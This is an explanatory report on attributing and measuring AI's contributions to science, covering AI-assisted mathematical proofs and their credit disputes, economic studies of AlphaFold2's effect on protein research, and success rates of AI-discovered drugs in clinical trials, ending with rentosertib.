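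**The Jacobian conjecture** concerns functions that use polynomials to send each point in space to another. The conjecture was that if such a function scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function must reverse it. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It was extremely quick to verify, as Tao noted at the time, because anyone with an algebra program can test the explicit formula. Tao also thought that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

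The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had sometimes made model fluids behave abnormally by applying forces that weren't smooth, but the prize version requires a smooth force. In September, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that blow-up can happen under a smooth force.

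**Yang–Mills theory** describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the simplest quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

**The Riemann hypothesis**, from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. Apart from some trivial ones, they all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they are all on the line through its middle, at ½.

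AI reached the full result in stages. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros lie to the right of ⅞. This limits the error in the predicted number of primes up to 10⁸⁰ to very roughly 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under the full hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude. For the zeta function, that proof implies both earlier results, so a list that counts all three separately is partly counting the same result more than once.

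Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. Volunteers confirmed it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. A 940-page human-written draft proof appeared at about the same time, and Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) says that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

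The code shows that the hypothesis is true but gives people almost no idea why. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already worked through the October result. Mathematicians can therefore probably learn more from that result for now, even though it proves less.

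People also contributed very different amounts to the two results. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, although it used a different procedure for the one about zeta zeros. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). Crediting the proof to either of them alone would be misleading.

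### The credit disputes

Attribution is harder when those involved disagree about what happened. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge before OpenAI's announcement. According to Live Science's September article *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says that those prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company has denied all the allegations.

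Lean can verify the theorem without any information about whether the model found the method itself or people at OpenAI steered it towards one they had heard was promising. The difference matters a great deal, however, for judging what AI can do. The model did the enormous amount of work needed to carry out the method in either case, using 10,000 agents and 88 hours, but it supplied the key idea only if it found the method itself. Dated records of the instructions given to the agents would be much better evidence of where the idea came from than the proof.

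On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than OpenAI's result. If they were already close in September, OpenAI may have brought the solution forward by only a few months. They might have taken longer without OpenAI's proof, though, if it helped them.

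In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The complaint concerns published work, so readers can check it by comparing the proof with the earlier papers, which they couldn't do if it concerned a private conversation. Missing citations make the AI's contribution look larger than it was, even if every step is correct. OpenAI had promised to improve the citations in future releases when it published its October results, three weeks before the Yang–Mills proof.

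OpenAI has given outsiders little to judge its other results by. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems in the October release.

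## What the release of AlphaFold2 changed in biology

Attribution is simpler for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, because it made the predictions itself and anyone can download them. Their effect on other people's research is harder to measure, but economists have a good chance of measuring it because the predictions came out almost all at once and biologists keep unusually complete public records of what they study. Several teams published estimates in 2025 and 2026. They used many of the same records but disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led biologists into new areas of research.

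### What a protein structure is and what it costs

A protein is a chain of typically several hundred amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A protein structure is a map of that shape.

Drug designers can use a protein's structure to find a place where a molecule might attach. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to replicate. Structural biologists solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit tightly into it, and the FDA approved the first of the resulting drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

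Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its structure takes difficult experiments. In X-ray crystallography, they crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images. According to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, one structure takes months to years of work and costs around $100,000 or more.

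Many attempts to determine a protein's structure also fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a large US programme, tried to industrialise the process between 2000 and 2017. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3% of the proteins the programme selected led to a finished structure.

Journals require scientists to deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. In about 50 years, scientists have deposited roughly 130,000 unique structures, which cover fewer than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

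### What AlphaFold2 predicts

AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. A neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB) combines many such clues to predict the protein's complete shape.

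The best test of these predictions is a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that other scientists have solved but not yet made public. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. The organisers had long treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

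AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. Above 70, the position of the protein's backbone is usually reliable. In the sample that Mohnen and Gans studied, 87% of the average protein's amino acids scored above 70. But in 2024, Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experiments and found that around 10% of the amino acids with very high scores were meaningfully out of place.

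Many proteins change shape as they work. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) explains that AlphaFold2 tends to predict only one dominant shape and does not account for experimental conditions that can alter it. A chemist who wants to know what shape a protein takes with a particular drug attached may still need an experiment.

### Why the release works as a natural experiment

In July 2021, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. It added another 560,000 that December. In July 2022, it expanded the database to over 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein (Google DeepMind, 2022).

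A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some subjects but not others, as a trial would, without a researcher arranging it. The release of AlphaFold2 comes fairly close. Few biologists had expected such accurate predictions, so they had little time to change their plans in advance. The predictions also added little about proteins that already had experimental structures, but gave biologists a good idea of the shapes of proteins that had none.

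Hill and Stein compare these two groups, which they call solved and unsolved. They use SwissProt, a database of about 570,000 proteins in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. Only about 8% of these proteins were solved before the release.

Before the release, solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted them, because biologists had started with the proteins that mattered most. Hill and Stein could therefore learn little about AlphaFold2 by comparing only the number of papers after the release, so they compare how much each group changed, a method known as difference-in-differences.

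Here is an invented example:

| Proteins | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
| Unsolved | 100 | 132 | 32% |

The solved proteins give an estimate of what would have happened to the unsolved ones without AlphaFold2. On that estimate, papers on unsolved proteins would also have grown by 10%, to 110. They reached 132, so the effect is 20%:

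```
effect = (132 / 100) / (1,100 / 1,000) − 1 = 0.20
```

Hill and Stein compare growth rates because the groups differ so much in size. Solved proteins gained 100 papers and unsolved ones only 32, so subtracting the raw increases would misleadingly make AlphaFold2 look harmful.

The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2. Nobody can observe that directly, but Hill and Stein found that the two groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020, which makes the assumption more plausible.

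The 20% is also a relative effect, so it doesn't show whether AlphaFold2 led to extra papers on unsolved proteins or drew scientists away from solved ones without adding to the total.

### Experiments continued, with predictions as a starting point

The rate at which structural biologists deposited new protein structures barely changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, and may have risen slightly, which suggests that AlphaFold2 has not fully replaced experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. Unfinished projects from before the release don't explain the steady rate, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data that scientists had collected after the release.

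Hill and Stein also found little sign that biologists had switched to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by about one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten. However, Hill and Stein cite a 2026 paper by Qian, who looked within narrow classes of proteins and found that structural biologists did move away from very well-predicted ones, especially those in little demand from other scientists. Both findings could be right, since shifts within classes may not show up in an average for the whole field.

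Biologists have good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments, including that AlphaFold2 makes errors and predicts a single shape for each protein. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter that is strongly critical of the AI industry, a later version of Hill and Stein's paper includes a survey of structural biologists. Only 6% said they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation always or most of the time.

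Structural biologists may also carry on with experiments because that is what they know how to do. But Hill and Stein note that leading journals still publish the results at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists value them. This is fairly weak evidence, because the papers' reviewers are presumably structural biologists too.

AlphaFold2 changed how biologists work out protein structures from X-ray experiments. X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a protein, so scientists usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the data. This method is called molecular replacement, and as a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold2's release, scientists used molecular replacement for just under half of the crystal structures with no detectable match in the Protein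 Data Bank (PDB). After the release, its use for such structures rose by 21 percentage points.

Scientists solving protein structures often started from AlphaFold2's predictions. By early 2024, among structures solved by molecular replacement with a named starting model, more than half of those without a close solved relative used an AlphaFold2 prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one. The timing and pattern make it very likely that AlphaFold2 caused the change.

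Making the final step of determining a protein's structure easier won't necessarily produce many more structures, because biologists still have to make the protein and grow the crystal. If those earlier steps limit the pace, most laboratories will finish about as many structures as before, though they may be able to attempt less familiar proteins.

### More research on unsolved proteins, but no clear change in drug research

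The effects outside structural biology seem to have been larger. Hill and Stein found that research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024, the increase was 35–40%. These figures leave out papers that report structures, so they cover work on what proteins do, how they interact and how they contribute to disease.

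Andrea Pauli's research on fertilisation in zebrafish is one example. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which had no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suggest that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and recognise Bouncer. They tested the idea in experiments and published the results in 2024.

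The size of the effect depends partly on which proteins count as solved. Biologists can learn a lot about a protein from the structure of a close relative, so Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if one 30% similar to it had been solved. The estimates fell to 7–17%, still clearly above zero.

The citations are harder to reconcile with the larger estimates. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold2 about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold2 caused the shift. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited it. If the entire 35–40% were extra papers, more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not have been written without AlphaFold2, yet at most about 3% of them cited it.

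Scientists often use a database without citing it, and some of the relative increase may come from slower growth in work on solved proteins. The gap is large enough that other causes could also contribute, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Hill and Stein also compared very short unsolved proteins just above and below 15 amino acids, because the database has no predictions for proteins shorter than that. Research grew much more on those with predictions, which supports the direction of their first result. But the estimated increase for 2024 ranged from twofold to 200-fold, so this comparison gives almost no information about the size of the effect.

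Testing whether small molecules act on particular proteins is one of the earliest steps towards a new drug. In ChEMBL, a database of published tests of this kind, they found no detectable shift towards unsolved proteins in the three years after the release.

The estimates are very noisy and could miss a substantial increase, because only 1% of the proteins had any such tests on record between 2017 and 2024. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret.

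If there really was no shift, one explanation is that biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that drugs could usefully target. Hill and Stein doubt this because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, while approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. The explanation could still be right, since a protein's structure can be known even if no approved drug acts on it.

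They think it more likely that a structure alone isn't enough to prompt drug research. Before testing thousands of molecules against a protein, a company wants to know that the protein matters in a disease. Before anyone solved the structure of HIV-1 protease, scientists had shown that the virus couldn't replicate without it. Biologists know much less about most unsolved proteins, although they are catching up. By 2024, research on unsolved proteins had grown by 60–100% relative to solved ones in several categories, including disease papers. If this explanation is right, drug research may follow in a few years.

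### More follow-up structures, but not more first ones

Every protein in Hill and Stein's main comparison received a prediction, but some predictions were much better than others. Mohnen and Gans use these differences to look again at experimental structures. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculate coverage, the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. They ask whether deposits grew faster after the release for proteins with higher coverage.

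Deposits rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to one with no coverage. Among proteins that already had a structure, follow-up deposits rose by 64%. These comparisons span an unusually wide gap, because very few proteins have coverage near zero. Between a protein in the top quarter for coverage and one in the bottom quarter, the difference was 14% for deposits and 21% for follow-up deposits.

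The yearly chance that an unsolved protein would get its first structure fell by an estimated 31% after AlphaFold2's release. But Mohnen and Gans also found a fall in a placebo test, which repeated the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold2.

When biologists solved a protein's structure for the first time, the protein was more often similar to known ones than before. Higher coverage made a first structure more likely for proteins with a close solved relative and less likely for remote ones, which made up more than half of the unsolved proteins.

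Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern with two opposing effects. A good prediction makes a first experimental structure less valuable, because scientists already have a fair idea of the shape. It also makes more detailed experiments cheaper, such as those that capture a protein in a different shape or with a drug attached. Structures from these experiments became more common, while first structures from a family of similar proteins and structures with new folds became rarer.

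The protein structures biologists deposit now could affect later AI systems, which will learn from them. Those systems will have more examples of proteins changing shape and binding to other molecules, but fewer from unexplored families. Laboratories have little reason to consider this when they choose which protein to study next.

The 41% figure can be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that total deposits barely changed, because it comes from a comparison between proteins, which cannot give the total. If laboratories moved experiments from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, deposits on the well-predicted proteins would rise relative to the others even if the field produced as many structures as before.

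A more serious reason for caution is that the raw data show the opposite pattern, with total deposits rising most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this largely to improvements in cryo-EM, which helped biologists solve large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes, for which AlphaFold2's confidence scores tend to be lower. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but the 41% appears only after they do so.

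### Comparing users with non-users

Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, reports a much larger number. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 deposited experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold2, supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

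The study classified researchers as users if their papers cited AlphaFold2, either directly or through a chain of other papers. To make the comparison fairer, it matched them with structural biologists who had similar records beforehand. Researchers who had adopted other important new methods in structural biology also increased their deposits, but by less than AlphaFold2 users did.

Matching can only account for differences that show up in the data. A biologist who has just won a grant to solve ten difficult structures has a good reason to start using AlphaFold2, but would have deposited more structures anyway. Another biologist with an identical record up to 2021 could easily have no such grant. This is a real concern because Yu (2026), cited by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2.

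Identifying users by their citations also creates a problem, because someone who solves a structure with the help of a prediction will probably cite AlphaFold2 in the resulting paper, while someone who solves nothing that year has less reason to. Using AlphaFold2 may lead researchers to deposit more structures, but depositing structures may also make them more likely to be counted as users. The Innovation Growth Lab report acknowledges that it can't establish strict causal links and that citations probably overstate how much people use the program.

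Users published only 2.5% more papers, so the 45–49% difference does not reflect a general increase in research output. It also doesn't imply a similar increase for the whole field. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers citing AlphaFold2. If these all came from users, and AlphaFold2 made users deposit 47% more, about a third of their structures would be extra. The field's total would then be only about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase that would be easy to miss in Hill and Stein's counts. The two studies are therefore compatible even if the whole difference between users and non-users is causal, which it probably isn't.

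The benefits may also depend on where scientists work. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, report that AlphaFold2 helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals. Yu found that it widened the citation gap between more and less cited structural biologists. These results can both be true, because some researchers at lower-ranked universities are highly productive, but they make it hard to say whether AlphaFold2 has made the field more equal.

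### Whether biologists moved to newer proteins

Sun and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Mohnen and Gans about unexplored proteins. They grouped the proteins in 245,396 PDB entries by similarity and calculated how much of each project dealt with a novel group. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold2 was released. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued.

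The change was concentrated among proteins with confident predictions and among papers that cited AlphaFold2. This suggests that AlphaFold2 was responsible, but the citations are weaker evidence than they seem, because biologists working on unfamiliar proteins most need a predicted starting model. They would be more likely to cite AlphaFold2 even if it had no influence on their choice of protein.

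The 4.4 points also depend on the assumption that the decline would have continued in a straight line. Sun and colleagues excluded research on COVID-19 but acknowledge they can't fully rule out an effect from laboratories reopening after the pandemic.

Some of the disagreement with Mohnen and Gans comes from how each team defines novelty:

| | Mohnen and Gans | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | The first structure of a particular protein | A structure from a group of similar proteins that had none until the past year or so |
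| Which proteins | SwissProt proteins known before 2017 | Proteins in the PDB generally |
| What they measure | The yearly chance that an unsolved protein gets a structure | The novel share of each project |
| Compared with | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts less well | The field's own earlier trend |

These definitions can classify the same structure differently. Suppose one team solves the first protein in a group, and six months later another team solves the same protein with a drug attached. Mohnen and Gans would count the second structure as a follow-up. Sun and colleagues could count it as novel, because they allow about a year for projects already under way.

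The studies also make different comparisons. If AlphaFold2 encouraged biologists to try new proteins of every kind, Sun and colleagues would see the effect in the field's trend, but Mohnen and Gans would miss it because their method removes any change common to all proteins.

This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins with confident predictions. For these same proteins, Mohnen and Gans found more follow-up work but no increase in first structures. That combination should make the novel share fall rather than level off. The difference might come from proteins outside SwissProt, the one-year allowance or the adjustments that Mohnen and Gans make. Finding out would require applying both definitions to the same set of structures.

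Innovation Growth Lab also associates AlphaFold2 with more novel structures, but it compared users with non-users. Biologists who already planned to study unfamiliar proteins may have been more likely to use the program, so the comparison can't settle whether AlphaFold2 caused the difference.

Studies agree more about biologists who use structures but don't solve them. Sun and colleagues used a language model to identify which papers mentioning genes drew on structural information. By 2025, the share of these papers about genes with no experimental structure was 5.2 percentage points, or about a fifth, higher than expected from the trend in other gene papers. Hill and Stein found a similar shift using a different database and comparison, so it is fairly likely that AlphaFold2 broadened the range of proteins that biologists study. It is still unclear whether it also broadened the range of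 proteins whose structures they solve.

### What 200 million predictions amount to

Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes AlphaFold2's 200 million predicted structures as a 1,500-fold increase over the proteins scientists had characterised in the laboratory. The arithmetic is right, but most of the main estimates of AlphaFold2's effect on research are in the tens of per cent, and Hill and Stein detected no clear shift in early drug research.

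The difference arises partly because a prediction and an experimental structure are not equivalent units, and partly because biologists have no immediate use for most of the predictions. SwissProt, which concentrates on the proteins that matter most to biologists, contains only about 0.3% as many proteins as AlphaFold2's database. Even in Hill and Stein's sample from SwissProt, only 14% of the proteins had at least one linked paper between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. That is about 77,000 proteins, or one for every 2,600 predictions.

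The predictions also shouldn't be valued at what the experiments would have cost, because nobody would have spent $20 trillion to solve 200 million structures at $100,000 each. Without AlphaFold2, biologists would have solved several thousand new structures a year and left the structures of nearly all other proteins unsolved.

Most of the effects economists have measured probably come from the first million predictions. The proteins compared by Hill and Stein and by Mohnen and Gans come from SwissProt, and the database already covered most of SwissProt by the end of 2021. The July 2022 expansion multiplied the number of predictions by more than 200 but added few of the proteins in either study.

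## Drug candidates in clinical trials

AlphaFold2 has not clearly changed which proteins drug researchers test. But drug companies use many other AI systems, and more than a hundred of the resulting drugs have reached clinical trials. Approved drugs should be among the easiest AI results to count, because regulators publish and date approvals, but people disagree about which drugs to credit to AI, and most candidates are still in early trials.

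### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Companies use AI at several points in the search for a drug that acts on a particular target, usually a protein:

- to find the target, for example by picking out a gene whose activity is unusual in diseased tissue
- to design a molecule that acts on a target people have already chosen
- to rank the hits from a laboratory screen, so that chemists make only the most promising ones
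- to find a new use for an existing drug, known as repurposing
- to choose the disease or the group of patients in which to test a drug.

A strict definition of an AI-discovered drug would require AI to have found the target or designed the molecule. The looser terms "AI-enabled" and "AI-assisted" can cover any of the five uses. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a set of programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. The largest group used AI to discover a molecule, typically for a target already known to biologists. A smaller group used it to find the target, and a handful did both.

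No regulator, including the FDA, decides which drugs qualify as AI-discovered, so everyone who counts them sets their own rules. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, includes a drug if its developer gives AI much of the credit for the target or the molecule in a press release, regulatory filing or peer-reviewed paper. Under that rule, companies largely classify their own products, and those trying to attract investors have a reason to give AI more credit. The count would leave out a drug whose developer used AI without mentioning it.

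### Pipeline counts

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the first analysis of how these drugs fare in trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning those built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. The count included vaccines, repurposed drugs and drugs aimed at AI-discovered targets, but not drugs that large pharmaceutical companies had found with their own AI.

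An earlier BCG count by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, included projects still in the laboratory as well as drugs in trials. Two newer counts cover only drugs in trials. Haque and Sai-Palm presented one, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at a 2026 cancer conference, and the trade publication Medspark produced the other. IntuitionLabs reports the figures for both.

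| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | By 2021 | Projects at AI-native companies, including laboratory work |
| 67 | 2023 | Drugs still in trials, from the BCG team's 75 |
| 117 | December 2025 | "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered trials |
| Over 173 | Early 2026 | "AI-designed" programmes in clinical development |

The 67 drugs were about 1% of the 6,147 then in clinical development, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*.

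These counts can't be combined to show a trend. Medspark's count rose sevenfold in little more than two years, from about two dozen programmes in late 2023, but the BCG team had found 67 that year. Medspark may have used a narrower definition, or it may have missed many programmes in 2023, in which case part of the rise comes from better searching.

The number of completed trials depends just as much on the counting rules. The BCG team counted ten drugs that had finished Phase 2 by December 2023, but two years later Haque and Sai-Palm counted only eight. The two teams must have used different criteria. Perhaps one included repurposed drugs or trials that companies had stopped early.

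Funding is an even worse guide to clinical progress. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind to build on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that this was 87% of the venture capital AI drug companies disclosed in the first half of the year. By the end of July, Isomorphic had not announced a drug in human trials.

### Success rates by phase

By December 2023, 24 of the BCG team's 75 drugs had completed Phase 1 and ten had completed Phase 2. A trade-press summary, *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, gives the number of successes and the historical rates for comparison:

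| Phase | Successes | Rate | Plausible range | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 30–40% |

Most reports round these to "80–90%" and "about 40%" and leave out how few drugs they rest on. The plausible range in the table is a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples:

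```
range = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share of drugs that succeeded, n is the number of drugs and z is 1.96. For four successes in ten, this gives (0.592 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 17% to 69%.

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1% of the time. But the FDA's guide for patients says that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At that rate, the chance of 21 or more successes rises to about 4%.

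The Phase 2 result is weak evidence because it covers only ten drugs. Even if AI had raised the true success rate to 60%, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing four or fewer successes. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 30% would take roughly 170 completed trials. It is therefore too early to conclude, as many people do, that AI has made no difference in Phase 2.

Other reports repeat these numbers without adding to them. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the data company PitchBook that also gives success rates of 80–90% for Phase 1 and 40% for Phase 2, and also has just ten completed trials, almost certainly the same ten. PitchBook reports the Phase 2 rate as an improvement because it compares it with an industry average of 29%, while the BCG team considered the same rate ordinary.

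A 2026 report by the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health-data company, uses a better comparison group. It compares AI-enabled programmes at emerging biopharma companies with other programmes at companies of the same segment and size. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. Their Phase 2 success rate was about the same as the other programmes', and too few had been through Phase 3 to analyse.

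The 75% is lower than the BCG team's 88% but well inside its plausible range, so the two are compatible. Roland describes the sample as relatively small but doesn't give its size or the comparison group's success rate, so readers can't work out whether chance might explain the difference. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before. Development slowed in 2025, partly because the average gap between successive trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

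If AI is good at designing molecules but less good at choosing targets, we would expect a better success rate in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Santoro (2026) argues that AI does well at designing molecules because chemistry has firm rules and plentiful data, while biologists only partly understand the causes of disease.

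The stage at which success rates improve has a large effect on cost. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase 1 trial and $13 million for a Phase 2 trial. Suppose that 100 drugs enter Phase 1, half of them pass and 40% of those pass Phase 2:

| | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Drugs reaching Phase 3 | Trial cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 20 | $52.5 million |
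| Better Phase 1 | 87.5% | 40% | 35 | $43.9 million |
| Better Phase 2 | 50% | 70% | 35 | $30.0 million |

Each improvement sends 75% more drugs to Phase 3. The better Phase 2 rate cuts the cost per drug reaching Phase 3 by 43%, but the better Phase 1 rate cuts it by only 16%, because the company has to pay for many more Phase 2 trials, most of which fail. BCG estimated that its Phase 1 and Phase 2 rates would roughly double a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming the usual Phase 3 success rate. Nearly all of that gain comes from the higher Phase 1 rate.

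### How selection could bias the rates

The BCG team compared drugs from young AI companies with drugs from the whole industry, but the two groups differ in more than their use of AI. A small company with one or two drugs has a strong reason to move a mediocre candidate into Phase 2, because dropping it might mean shutting down. A large company with 50 candidates can drop one and continue with the rest. The small company would have a higher success rate in Phase 1 without having a better drug. IQVIA's method reduces this problem by comparing small companies with each other.

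AI companies also tend to pick familiar targets. Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found that more than 60% of these companies' disclosed targets were enzymes, a class that drug developers know well. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes deal with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

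The choice of targets could account for a good part of the difference in success rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of drugs for established targets pass Phase 1 and only 50% of drugs for new ones do, whoever designs them. If established targets make up 80% of the AI companies' drugs and 40% of everyone else's, the AI companies will have a success rate of 74% and everyone else 62%, even though AI has done nothing to improve the molecules.

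Repurposed drugs probably raise the rate further, because people have often taken them already. They made up about 15% of the AI pipeline by 2023 but dominated it before 2020. Drugs that entered trials early are the most likely to have completed Phase 1 by 2023, so repurposed drugs may well make up more than 15% of the 24 that had done so.

Analysts must also decide how to count a drug that a company drops for commercial reasons. There were several such cases in Phase 2, according to the trade-press summary of the BCG study. If three of the six Phase 2 failures were business decisions, leaving them out would raise the success rate from 40% to 57%. Excluding a drug might be fair if the company had run out of money. But companies sometimes cite "strategic reasons" for dropping a drug that was not working very well, and outsiders rarely see enough data to tell.

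### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest example of an AI-discovered drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause and a high death rate.

One of Insilico's systems searched data on gene activity and picked out TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive scarring. A lead investigator on the later trials says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A second system then generated molecules to block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that each molecule had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular point on the enzyme, while another part of the molecule filled a deep pocket nearby.

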